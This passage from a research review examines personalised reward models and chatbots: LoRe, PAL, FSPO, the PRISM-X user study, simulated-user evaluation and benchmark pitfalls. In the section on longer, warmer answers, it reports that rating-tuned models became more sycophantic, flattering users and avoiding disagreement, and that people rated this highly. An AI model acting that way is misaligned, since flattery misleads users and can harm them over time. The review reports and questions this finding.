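*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives each user their own weights on a small set of shared reward components. For a new user, it keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose everyone in training either liked longer answers or didn't care about length, and LoRe learned two components with the stance vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, 0) for truthfulness and length. Any mixture of these puts a user's stance on length between 0 and 0.5. If a new user, Omar, has a stance of −0.5, the closest fit is 0, which treats Omar as indifferent to length no matter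 how many choices he supplies.

Other methods learn types of user. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each user by an ideal point and scores a response higher the closer it is to that point. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes. If one prototype represents a preference for 100-word answers and another for 300-word answers, PAL can represent anyone in between, but it would treat someone who wants 30 words as wanting 100. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to people outside the range of its prototypes.

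*P-GenRM* also groups users into prototypes and gives the average score from similar users the same weight as the average from the user's own choices. For a person with no close match, half of the final score therefore reflects the tastes of people who aren't much like them.

The remaining approach puts the newcomer's choices in the prompt. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on many users' choices in this format, so that it learns to predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones. Eight choices between two responses can form only 2⁸ = 256 patterns, so the model has to infer the person's other preferences from associations it learned in training. If everyone in training who preferred museums to nightclubs also preferred quiet holidays, the model will probably misjudge someone who likes museums and crowded beaches.

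Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the error for new users, for a simplified version of PAL. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it has two parts:

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / m)

Here D is the number of features that describe a response, K is the number of prototypes, N is the number of seen users and m is the number of choices from the newcomer. The first part shrinks as more people contribute to training. The second shrinks as the newcomer makes more choices, halving when m quadruples. But the proof assumes that newcomers come from the same population as the seen users. It also measures error relative to the best fit that K prototypes allow, so the limit excludes the extra error for a person whom no mixture of prototypes fits.

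### The same summaries with two kinds of label

PAL's best-known result comes from summaries of Reddit posts. Given 10 choices from each of 31 new users, its larger version correctly predicted 91.6% of their remaining choices, compared with 92.8% for users seen in training. Chen and colleagues report that PAL beat the previous best method by 1.7 points for seen users and 36 points for new ones.

Those two gains differ mostly because the other method, P-DPO, did worse on new users. It learns a representation of each known user or group but treats all new users alike, so its accuracy fell from 91% to 55%. PAL's gain over ordinary DPO, which has no personalisation, was 34 points for seen users and 36 for unseen ones.

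The labels also made the task easy. Real workers had rated the summaries, but Chen and colleagues replaced their choices with a rule about length. They randomly assigned 70% of the new users to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones. The model only had to identify which group each new user belonged to, and the training data contained both groups. If the labels followed the rule exactly, one choice would have been enough to identify a user's group.

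Bose and colleagues used summaries from the same collection, along with the workers' own choices, and found much smaller gains. The table shows accuracy for unseen users in both studies. "Pooled" means DPO in the first row and an ordinary reward model in the others.

| Data | Choices from each new user | Pooled | Personalised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, labels assigned by length (PAL) | 10 | 55.4% | 91.6% | 36.3 |
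| Reddit, workers' own labels, 100 training pairs per seen user (LoRe) | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% | 6.2 |
| The same, with 150 training pairs (LoRe) | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 |
| PRISM (LoRe) | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% | 10.0 |
| PersonalLLM, users who disagree most (LoRe) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% | 6.9 |
| PersonalLLM, users who disagree least (LoRe) | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% | 3.0 |

Bose and colleagues also tested PAL on the workers' own labels. It beat the pooled model by 4.9 points with the smaller training set and trailed it by 0.5 with the larger one. The two studies used different people and base models, but those differences are unlikely to explain why a 36-point gain nearly disappeared. Labels based on workers' actual choices left much less room for personalisation to improve on the pooled model.

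Adding data also improved accuracy for new workers more than personalisation did. Fifty extra pairs from each of the 20 seen workers raised the pooled model's accuracy by 4.3 points, and personalising with LoRe then added another 2.4.

### Four choices per person on PRISM

LoRe's result on PRISM is more impressive because it relied on so few choices, and those came from real people. Bose and colleagues split the participants into 643 seen and 643 unseen users, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. LoRe scored 71.0% for both groups. PAL scored 70.8% for seen users but only 59.0% for unseen ones, below the pooled model's 61.0%. When new users supplied more choices, LoRe improved steadily while PAL and VPL hardly changed.

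A gain of 10 points from about four choices is still surprising. On Ryan and colleagues' filtered version of PRISM, the best personalised model beat the pooled one by only half a point, and in Rezk and colleagues' comparison a pooled model came first. The studies built their preference pairs differently, which may explain some of the gap. A simple control would be to give LoRe another person's four choices, since any gain that remained could not come from knowing the user.

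Later papers compare LoRe with newer methods, but the comparisons are hard to combine. *PerSPL* (2026) gives LoRe and its own method the same features from a strong reward model, but runs VPL and PAL on the much older and smaller language models specified in their released code. On its Chatbot Arena data, it calculates accuracy over all pairs for VPL and PAL, but averages the accuracies of individual users for the other methods. The two figures can differ when some users label more pairs than others. For example, if a model gets 80% of one user's 90 test pairs right and 40% of another user's 10, its accuracy is 76% over all pairs but 60% when averaged over users.

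Results can also depend heavily on the base model. Poddar and colleagues reported 74.75% accuracy for VPL on UF-P-2. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which argues for training on each user's choices at the time of use, VPL scored about 50% on the same benchmark with two newer base models. It also scored about 50% on PersonalLLM, where Bose and colleagues' version of VPL had reached 84% to 93% for new users. Their version started from a reward model that was right on 76% to 84% of those users' pairs without further training, so much of its accuracy may have come from that model.

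### From simulated users to real ones

Singh and colleagues went further than splitting one dataset. They trained FSPO only on simulated users and then tested it on people. For the main experiment, they generated 1,500 personas from combinations of age, gender and region. When they checked these users for consistency, a language model looked for cases where the persona didn't settle which of two responses the user would prefer. It then picked one at random and added a matching detail to the description. They also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because they wanted enough overlap for the model to apply what it learned from one user to another.

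On new simulated users and new questions, FSPO's responses beat those of the base model, Llama 3.2 3B, in 82.6% of comparisons, with GPT-4o judging from the user's persona. But ordinary preference training on the same kind of data, with no information about the user, beat the base model in 72.4%. More than two-thirds of FSPO's gain above 50% therefore required no personalisation.

| Choices from each new user | FSPO's win rate over the base model |
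|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% |
| 2 | 69.3% |
| 4 | 72.1% |
| 8 | 82.6% |

FSPO outperformed the unpersonalised training with eight choices but not with four. A version that wrote a description of the user before answering reached 90.3%, almost the same as a model given the true persona (90.9%).

The human study had 50 participants, recruited evenly across genders and continents. Each labelled nine pairs and then compared responses to 11 new questions. Participants preferred FSPO's responses 68% of the time over the base model's, and 72% of the time over those from a model fine-tuned on the same simulated data. Singh and colleagues matched the responses for length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so longer responses cannot explain the preference for FSPO.

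This is good evidence that training on simulated users can produce a model that real strangers prefer. It is less clear how much of the preference came from personalisation. Neither baseline in the human study had received ordinary preference training, which accounted for most of the gain in the simulation, so participants could have liked FSPO's responses because they were better in general. The questions were also mostly requests for recommendations, such as what to do at the weekend, and Singh and colleagues deliberately left out political and moral values.

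Singh and colleagues also report 82.8% accuracy on choices by held-out PRISM users, against 61.7% for unpersonalised training. This gain is larger than LoRe's, but the short appendix on the experiment omits the number of people and how the pairs were split. The split matters because the model that wins the opening turn of a PRISM conversation writes all the later responses. If a user's examples and test pairs came from the same conversation, the later text could reveal which opening response had won.

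### New subjects

There is much less evidence on new subjects. The clearest test is in *PersRM-R1*, whose reward model receives a sample of someone's writing and judges which of two texts is closer to that person's style. The researchers trained it on news articles, emails and essays by 63 authors, then tested it on blogs, interview transcripts and chat logs by three other authors, using 439 pairs.

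The 7-billion-parameter version was right on 92.3% of these pairs, compared with 72.4% for the model it started from. It scored about 94% on familiar genres, so its accuracy dropped only slightly on new ones. But Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model with no training for this task, scored 93.7% on the new genres. A large enough model seems able to recognise a style across genres without training for it.

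The dataset may also contain shortcuts. Some correct answers were the author's own text with up to six words replaced by synonyms, and some wrong answers were off-topic text from a language model. A model could solve many such pairs by matching vocabulary or detecting machine-written prose. The 439 pairs give a fairly precise average, but they cover only three authors, so the result is little evidence of how performance varies from person to person.

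Writing style also transfers more easily than preferences about answers, because people carry habits of phrasing from emails to blogs but may want different kinds of answer on different subjects. The way people write doesn't necessarily match what they like to read, either. PRISM would allow a more relevant test because many participants held all three types of conversation. Researchers could learn a person's preferences from unguided conversations about recipes or travel, then predict that person's choices on controversial subjects.

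### How disagreement changes the ranking of methods

Dong and colleagues tested the same eight methods on P-Soups, PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries, which have very different amounts of disagreement. Their comparison helps explain why the gains differ so much between studies. The table shows average accuracy for users seen in training, using the largest training sets.

| Method | P-Soups | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
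|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's ID added to the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Similar past choices added to the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO, which learns to predict from a few examples | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Shared reward model with a learned vector for each user | 86% | 88% | 68% |

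The shared model with user vectors came first on all three datasets, but its lead over the pooled model fell from 37 points on P-Soups to 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on Reddit. The order of the other methods changed between datasets. Separate models were second on the two simulated datasets but worse than the pooled model on Reddit, and GPO was third on PersonalLLM but near chance on P-Soups. With only 1,000 training samples from P-Soups, separate models scored 74% and the shared model 55%, the reverse of their final order.

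The shared model's lead was largest on P-Soups partly because that dataset was designed to include so much disagreement between users. A method that predicted 86% of each user's choices on every dataset would beat a majority vote by about 31 percentage points on P-Soups but by only 2 on the Reddit summaries.

The real methods scored far below 86% on Reddit. The pooled model reached 64%, about 20 points below the majority vote. The vote may include the user's own choice, which would inflate its score, but the gap suggests that the main difficulty on Reddit is predicting what most people like. A better non-personalised reward model could help more than any knowledge of the individual user.

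Chen and colleagues met the same problem with images. They suspected that existing image preference data contained little real disagreement because strict instructions had led raters to judge alike. So they added colour filters to the images and assigned one group of users to prefer red tones and another to prefer blue. PAL then scored up to 95.2%, against 75.4% for a pooled model. Such an experiment shows that a method can detect a difference in taste, but it doesn't estimate how often real users differ that much.

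### Adapting to newcomers and to the odd one out

Dong and colleagues found that a shared model worked best for seen users, but it needs a trained vector for each user, which new users don't have. They therefore tested other methods on new PersonalLLM users. With 30 choices from each person, GPO reached 83%, compared with 74% for the pooled model and 85% for separate models trained on each user's full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave only 73%, and fine-tuning the pooled model on the new choices lowered its score to 71%.

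These results are encouraging for GPO, but they come from the only one of the three datasets where it had done well for seen users.

Dong and colleagues also looked at one of the eight simulated PersonalLLM users who agreed with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model was right for this user 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. A separate reward model raised accuracy to 71%. The shared model with user vectors was the best on average, but it reached only 57% for this user, compared with 83% to 95% for the other seven.

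One would expect this if sharing pulls an unusual person towards the majority. GPO is an exception, scoring 81% for this user, but it fell below 50% for two of the other users. The minority user had also contributed to training, whereas a newcomer with equally unusual tastes would have to rely on components, types or associations learned from other people.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

Training on personal preferences can damage a reward model's other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was good at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers, trained it on each dataset, and tested it again on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is agreed to be better.

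| Trained on | Pooled model: safety, reasoning | Separate models: safety, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 92%, 84% | 92%, 84% |
| P-Soups | 70%, 58% | 82%, 77% |
| PersonalLLM | 83%, 75% | 88%, 83% |
| Reddit summaries | 87%, 83% | 93%, 84% |

They call these losses a "personalization tax", but the pooled model, which isn't personalised, lost more than the separate models on every dataset. The losses seem to come from the training data. P-Soups labels reward style regardless of safety, and pooling its users' opposite choices adds direct contradictions, a conflict that personalisation partly avoids.

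After training on P-Soups, separate reward models were 10 points worse at recognising the safer answer. A chatbot trained on their scores might learn to give less safe answers, but Dong and colleagues tested only the reward models.

### New people with familiar tastes

When users are split at random, the new people resemble those in training. In PAL's Reddit experiment, every new user belonged to one of two types already seen in training. In Bose and colleagues' most divided PersonalLLM population, nearly every user follows one of ten reward models, so each new user shares a main preference with about 100 of the 1,000 users seen in training. PRISM's unseen users are real people, but they were recruited through the same website as the 643 in training. FSPO's human participants differ most from the training data, although Singh and colleagues recruited them to match the traits used to build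 the personas.

Success in these tests shows that a model can work out which familiar tastes a new person has, but not that it can serve someone whose tastes were rare or absent in training. Researchers could test this with simulated users by leaving one of PersonalLLM's ten reward models out of training, along with the users who mainly follow it, and then testing on those users. With real users, they could report accuracy separately for the people whom the pooled model predicts worst.

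Average accuracy across new users can hide losses for some of them. If personalisation raised accuracy by 10 points for 95% of new users and lowered it by 20 points for the other 5%, the average would still rise by 8.5 points.

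## Do benchmark gains appear when real people use the models?

A benchmark gain matters to people who use a chatbot only if they prefer the answers it writes for them. *PRISM-X* is the most direct test of this for PRISM. In September 2025, a team led by Hannah Rose Kirk, first author of the original PRISM paper, brought back 530 of the 1,500 participants, almost two years after the first study. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

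- a generic model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as Meta released it
- a pooled model, which was the same Llama after DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings
- an individual model, which learned from the same ratings but also had ten learned vectors for each participant, which work like extra words at the start of a prompt
- a prompted model, which had no further training but received a written description of the participant

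In each of four rounds, participants wrote a prompt, saw all four responses side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to every model for at least two minutes in total, ranked the four conversations and rated each from 0 to 100. They also bid for a weekly subscription to each model and learned only afterwards that no subscriptions were on offer.

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly bid, compared with generic |
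|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 points | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 points | −$0.22 |

If the four models were equally good, each would get 25% of first choices. Training on PRISM therefore produced models that its participants preferred, even two years later. The advantage was moderate. In the final rankings, the individual model beat the generic one in about 59% of comparisons, and the pooled model beat it in 58%.

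### What knowing the individual added

The pooled and individual models learned from the same ratings, so the gap between them, 1.46 points out of 100, is the best available estimate of how much the individual model gained from PRISM's data on particular people. The pooled model had three-quarters of the individual model's advantage in ratings. In the final rankings, the individual model beat the pooled model only 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

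Even the 1.46-point gap may be an overestimate. Technical errors affected 6.7% of conversations, and the pooled model had more of them than the others. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they also found that the gap fell to 0.90 points when they excluded conversations with an error, 0.68 when they excluded all rounds containing one, and 0.41 when they excluded every participant who had seen one. The individual model's lead in first choices held up better, but it was only borderline statistically significant to begin with.

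Participants could not reliably tell which models had information about them. They rated the pooled model 5.5 points above the generic one for seeming to know their preferences, although neither had any information about them. The prompted model, which did, scored 3.9 points below the generic one. Participants seem to have taken a good answer as a sign of personalisation.

The gap may be small because most PRISM ratings reflect shared tastes, as Li and colleagues believe, but there are other possible explanations. Each person had contributed only about six conversations, perhaps too few to reveal their tastes. The researchers also tried only one way of tuning a model to individuals. That method builds each person's vectors from ten shared components, and half of its training objective replaces the person with a generic user, which favours learning what suits everyone. The model was small,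 and its instructions limited answers to about 50 words, which left little room for differences in depth or structure. The pooled model may also have adapted to people indirectly, through the subjects they raised and the way they wrote.

Changed preferences are a less likely explanation. When participants reread the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. Almost half edited their instructions when invited to, but most edits were small. These results give some support to the common assumption that a person's stances stay constant, though people easily agree with things they wrote themselves.

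The experiment also lacked a model tuned to someone else's choices, the same control that LoRe's result on PRISM needs.

### Why the prompted model came last

The prompted model's poor result matters because commercial assistants mostly personalise by adding information about the user to the prompt. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four versions of this model. Each version used either the 8-billion-parameter Llama or a 70-billion-parameter one, and its prompt included either the participant's demographics alone or their demographics, their own instructions and a GPT-4o summary of their past choices.

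The kind of description made little difference, but the larger model's conversations scored 6 points lower than the smaller one's. Assuming participants were split about evenly between the two sizes, the smaller prompted model scored less than a point below the generic model, and the larger scored more than 6 points below it. The larger model had no generic version, so it is unclear whether the description or the model's usual style put people off. The prompted model also wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of why it scored lower. The researchers expect prompting to work better with the strongest commercial models.

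Participants also found it more acceptable for an AI to learn from their ratings or written instructions (74 out of 100 on average) than from their demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physical reactions such as facial expressions (52.5).

### A subject outside the original study

Three of the four rounds repeated PRISM's conversation types. In the fourth, participants were asked to discuss their emotional wellbeing, which was not one of the original types. The tuned models kept most of their advantage in that round.

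| Rating advantage over the generic model | Original conversation types | Emotional wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Individual model | 6.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Pooled model | 4.5 points | 3.7 points |

Neither fall is statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The individual model's advantage could plausibly have been anywhere from 3.7 points smaller to 2.3 points larger on wellbeing than elsewhere. Wellbeing was also not an entirely new subject, since people had discussed their relationships in PRISM's values-guided conversations.

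This is evidence of transfer across topics. The experiment did not test transfer to new preference dimensions, because the researchers did not leave any dimension out of training. If the models learned from PRISM that people like specific, friendly answers, they could apply the same lesson to a conversation about stress. The experiment also did not test transfer to new people, because everyone in it had contributed to the training data.

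Most of the gain that transferred also did not come from tailoring the model to individuals. The individual model scored about 1.6 points higher than the pooled one on wellbeing, similar to its lead elsewhere, but with a quarter of the data this difference cannot be distinguished from zero.

### Longer, warmer and more agreeable answers

In the original PRISM ratings, longer responses scored higher. Models tuned on those ratings wrote longer first responses, averaging 355 characters against 306 for the generic model. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the first choice by 1.57. The researchers repeated their main comparisons, adjusting for length. In the table, odds of 1 mean no advantage over the generic model.

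| Measure | Individual: before, after | Pooled: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the first choice | 1.46, 1.14 | 1.31, 1.02 |
| Odds of being ranked first | 1.70, 1.19 | 1.60, 1.19 |
| Rating advantage | 5.78, 3.26 points | 4.33, 2.54 points |

The individual model keeps an advantage after adjusting for length, so the researchers conclude that personalisation helps in ways that length cannot explain. The first choices support this, but the two tuned models are level in the final rankings after adjustment. The adjustment for rankings and ratings used the length of the whole conversation. People may talk longer to a model they like, so this could remove some real preference along with the effect of length.

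Tuning also changed the style of the answers. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 for several traits, including sycophancy (flattering users and avoiding disagreement), relationship-seeking (acting as a friend more than a tool) and specificity (concrete, tailored content). The tuned models scored higher on all three than the generic and prompted models, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait. Multiplying the change in each trait by its association with ratings gives a rough estimate of how much that change may have contributed to the ratings.

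| Feature | Change with tuning | Associated change in rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 points per unit | 2.2 points |
| Length of conversation | +297 characters | 0.64 points per 100 characters | 1.9 points |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 points per unit | 1.1 points |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 points per unit | 0.7 points |

These add up to about 6 points, and the tuned models led the other two by about 7 on average. The associations may not be causal, but if they are, a model could gain most of that lead without knowing anything about the individual user. Specificity is an improvement by most standards, but sycophancy is harder to defend. An experiment lasting under an hour can show that people like being agreed with, but not whether months of it are good for them.

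### Simulated versions of the same people

The researchers also ran the experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o simulated each participant using their demographics, self-description and instructions for an AI. It ranked the four models in two versions of the experiment, one based on the participant's real conversations and the other on its own conversations with the models. As a baseline for both, the researchers checked how well participants' ratings matched the rankings those same participants gave.

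| Source of the prediction | Picks the participant's favourite of four | Orders a pair of models as the participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| Simulated user with its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| Simulated user reading the real conversations | 40.1% | about 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |

(The last column is converted from Kendall's tau.)

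Averaged over all users, the simulations' estimates of the models' popularity had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ones. But each correlation rests on only four models, two of which were clearly more popular than the others. The simulated users who read the real conversations also wrongly ranked the pooled model above the individual one, and that comparison matters most for personalisation.

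Simulated users can match people's average preferences while predicting individual choices poorly. They favoured longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers about as much as people did, which is enough to rank the models even without information about how participants differ. By one of the study's estimates, participants ranked the individual model first about 31% of the time. A judge that always picked that model would have predicted participants' first choices about as well as the simulated users who held their own conversations.

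Some of the errors came from the order in which the models were listed. Simulated users with their own conversations ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, although the order was random. People's choices ranged only from 23% to 29% across the four positions. The simulated users also flattered the models more, wrote less naturally and chose blander topics, such as work–life balance. The models gave them more opinionated and more sycophantic answers than they gave people. A simulated evaluation can therefore misjudge how a model behaves as well as how much people like it.

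For benchmarks labelled by simulated users, the consequences depend on how the users are defined. A P-Soups user who wants concise answers is defined by that preference, so GPT-4's labels can't misrepresent a real person. Such a benchmark can still test whether a method follows a preference. The problem is more serious when a model role-plays a real person, as in the version of PRISM that *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* used. Suppose a method predicts 90% of a simulated user's choices, and those choices match the real person's on 61% of pairs. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the method will predict the real person's choices only 59% of the time.

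GPT-4o is now an old model, and putting a profile in a prompt is a simple way to simulate someone. Another is to show the simulator how the person judged earlier cases. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tests this and reports average gains of 1.4 points for judgements of helpfulness and 2.8 for harmlessness over a judge with no personal examples. For most evaluators, their own examples worked better than other people's, so the judge did pick up a little about the individual.

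### How accurate could a perfect model be?

The participants gave both ratings and rankings within minutes, but the two implied the same order for only about 79% of pairs. This inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their labels.

The researchers treat self-consistency as a ceiling, but a perfect model could score higher than 79%. Suppose people follow their real preference on any pair with probability q, and make independent errors each time they answer. Two answers then agree with probability

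q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 79% between two answers from the same person implies that each answer matches their real preference about 88% of the time (q ≈ 0.88). A model that knew the real preference would therefore match a single answer about 88% of the time, more often than a second answer would, because the second answer can also be wrong.

That calculation assumes every pair is equally difficult. At the other extreme, people might be perfectly consistent on 57% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Their answers would again agree on 79% of pairs, but the best possible accuracy would also be 79%. The limit for these comparisons is therefore between 79% and 88%.

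The limit will differ for other data, since people would probably agree with themselves less after a month than after a few minutes, and dropping near-ties from a benchmark makes its labels more consistent. Even so, most accuracies on PRISM participants' own choices are well below this range, so inconsistency is not yet the main obstacle. Singh and colleagues' 82.8% is within the range, which is another reason to want details of how they split their pairs.

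### Other studies with people

Smaller studies have reported larger benefits. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, 28 volunteers each chose between pairs of answers to 15 prompts. The researchers used those choices to personalise GPT-4o's answers to 15 more prompts, and the volunteers preferred the personalised versions 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Singh and colleagues found a similar rate, 68%, with 50 participants.

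Like Singh and colleagues' human test, this one had no comparison model trained in the same way on other people's choices, so the gain may not have come from personalisation. Without such a model, *PRISM-X* would have compared only the individual and generic models, and personalisation would have appeared to add 5.78 points instead of 1.46.

A much larger study found little benefit from personalising a chatbot through its prompt. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a profile from a long survey, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's had neither. Participants noticed the personalisation. But all three groups came to see their chatbot as more competent and useful, and personalisation did not significantly speed this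 up.

The null result does not rule out a small benefit. Akbulut and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. In *PRISM-X*, the individual model's advantage over the generic one is about 0.27 standard deviations by a similar calculation, and its advantage over the pooled model is only 0.07. Each person in the five-day study also used just one chatbot, which makes small differences harder to detect than in a side-by-side test.

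After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. In the group with summaries, the chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so knowledge about the user cannot have been the cause. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may have caused this. The prompted model in *PRISM-X* had similar instructions, and it too did worse than a model without them.

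Prompting can also fail because the information in the prompt is wrong or irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues, whose annotators judged personalised answers no better than generic ones in over half of cases, also had annotators check the facts about users that a language model extracted from their conversations. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. The most common problem was overgeneralising, such as concluding that someone "is learning French" from one translation request. Models also judged 20% to 40% more facts relevant to a new prompt than people did.

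Letting users correct such mistakes may help. Balepur and colleagues built a research tool that lets users see and edit its profile of them and its plans for a report. In an early trial, all five participants preferred its personalised reports to generic ones. In later interviews, 21 participants were satisfied with 73% of the profiles, plans and reports, but identified nine kinds of error that the automated evaluation had missed, including profiles that overstated their expertise.

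| Study | People | What they compared | Result | Control trained on other people's choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRISM-X* | 530 | Individual and pooled models | 1.46 points in favour of individual; 51% of rankings | Yes |
| *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* | 28 | Personalised answers and GPT-4o's originals | 67% preferred personalised | No |
| Singh and colleagues | 50 | Personalised model and its base model | 68% preferred personalised | No |
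| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Chatbots with and without personal information, in separate groups | No significant difference in the growth of perceived usefulness | Not applicable |
| Balepur and colleagues, early trial | 5 | Personalised and generic reports | All preferred personalised | Not applicable |
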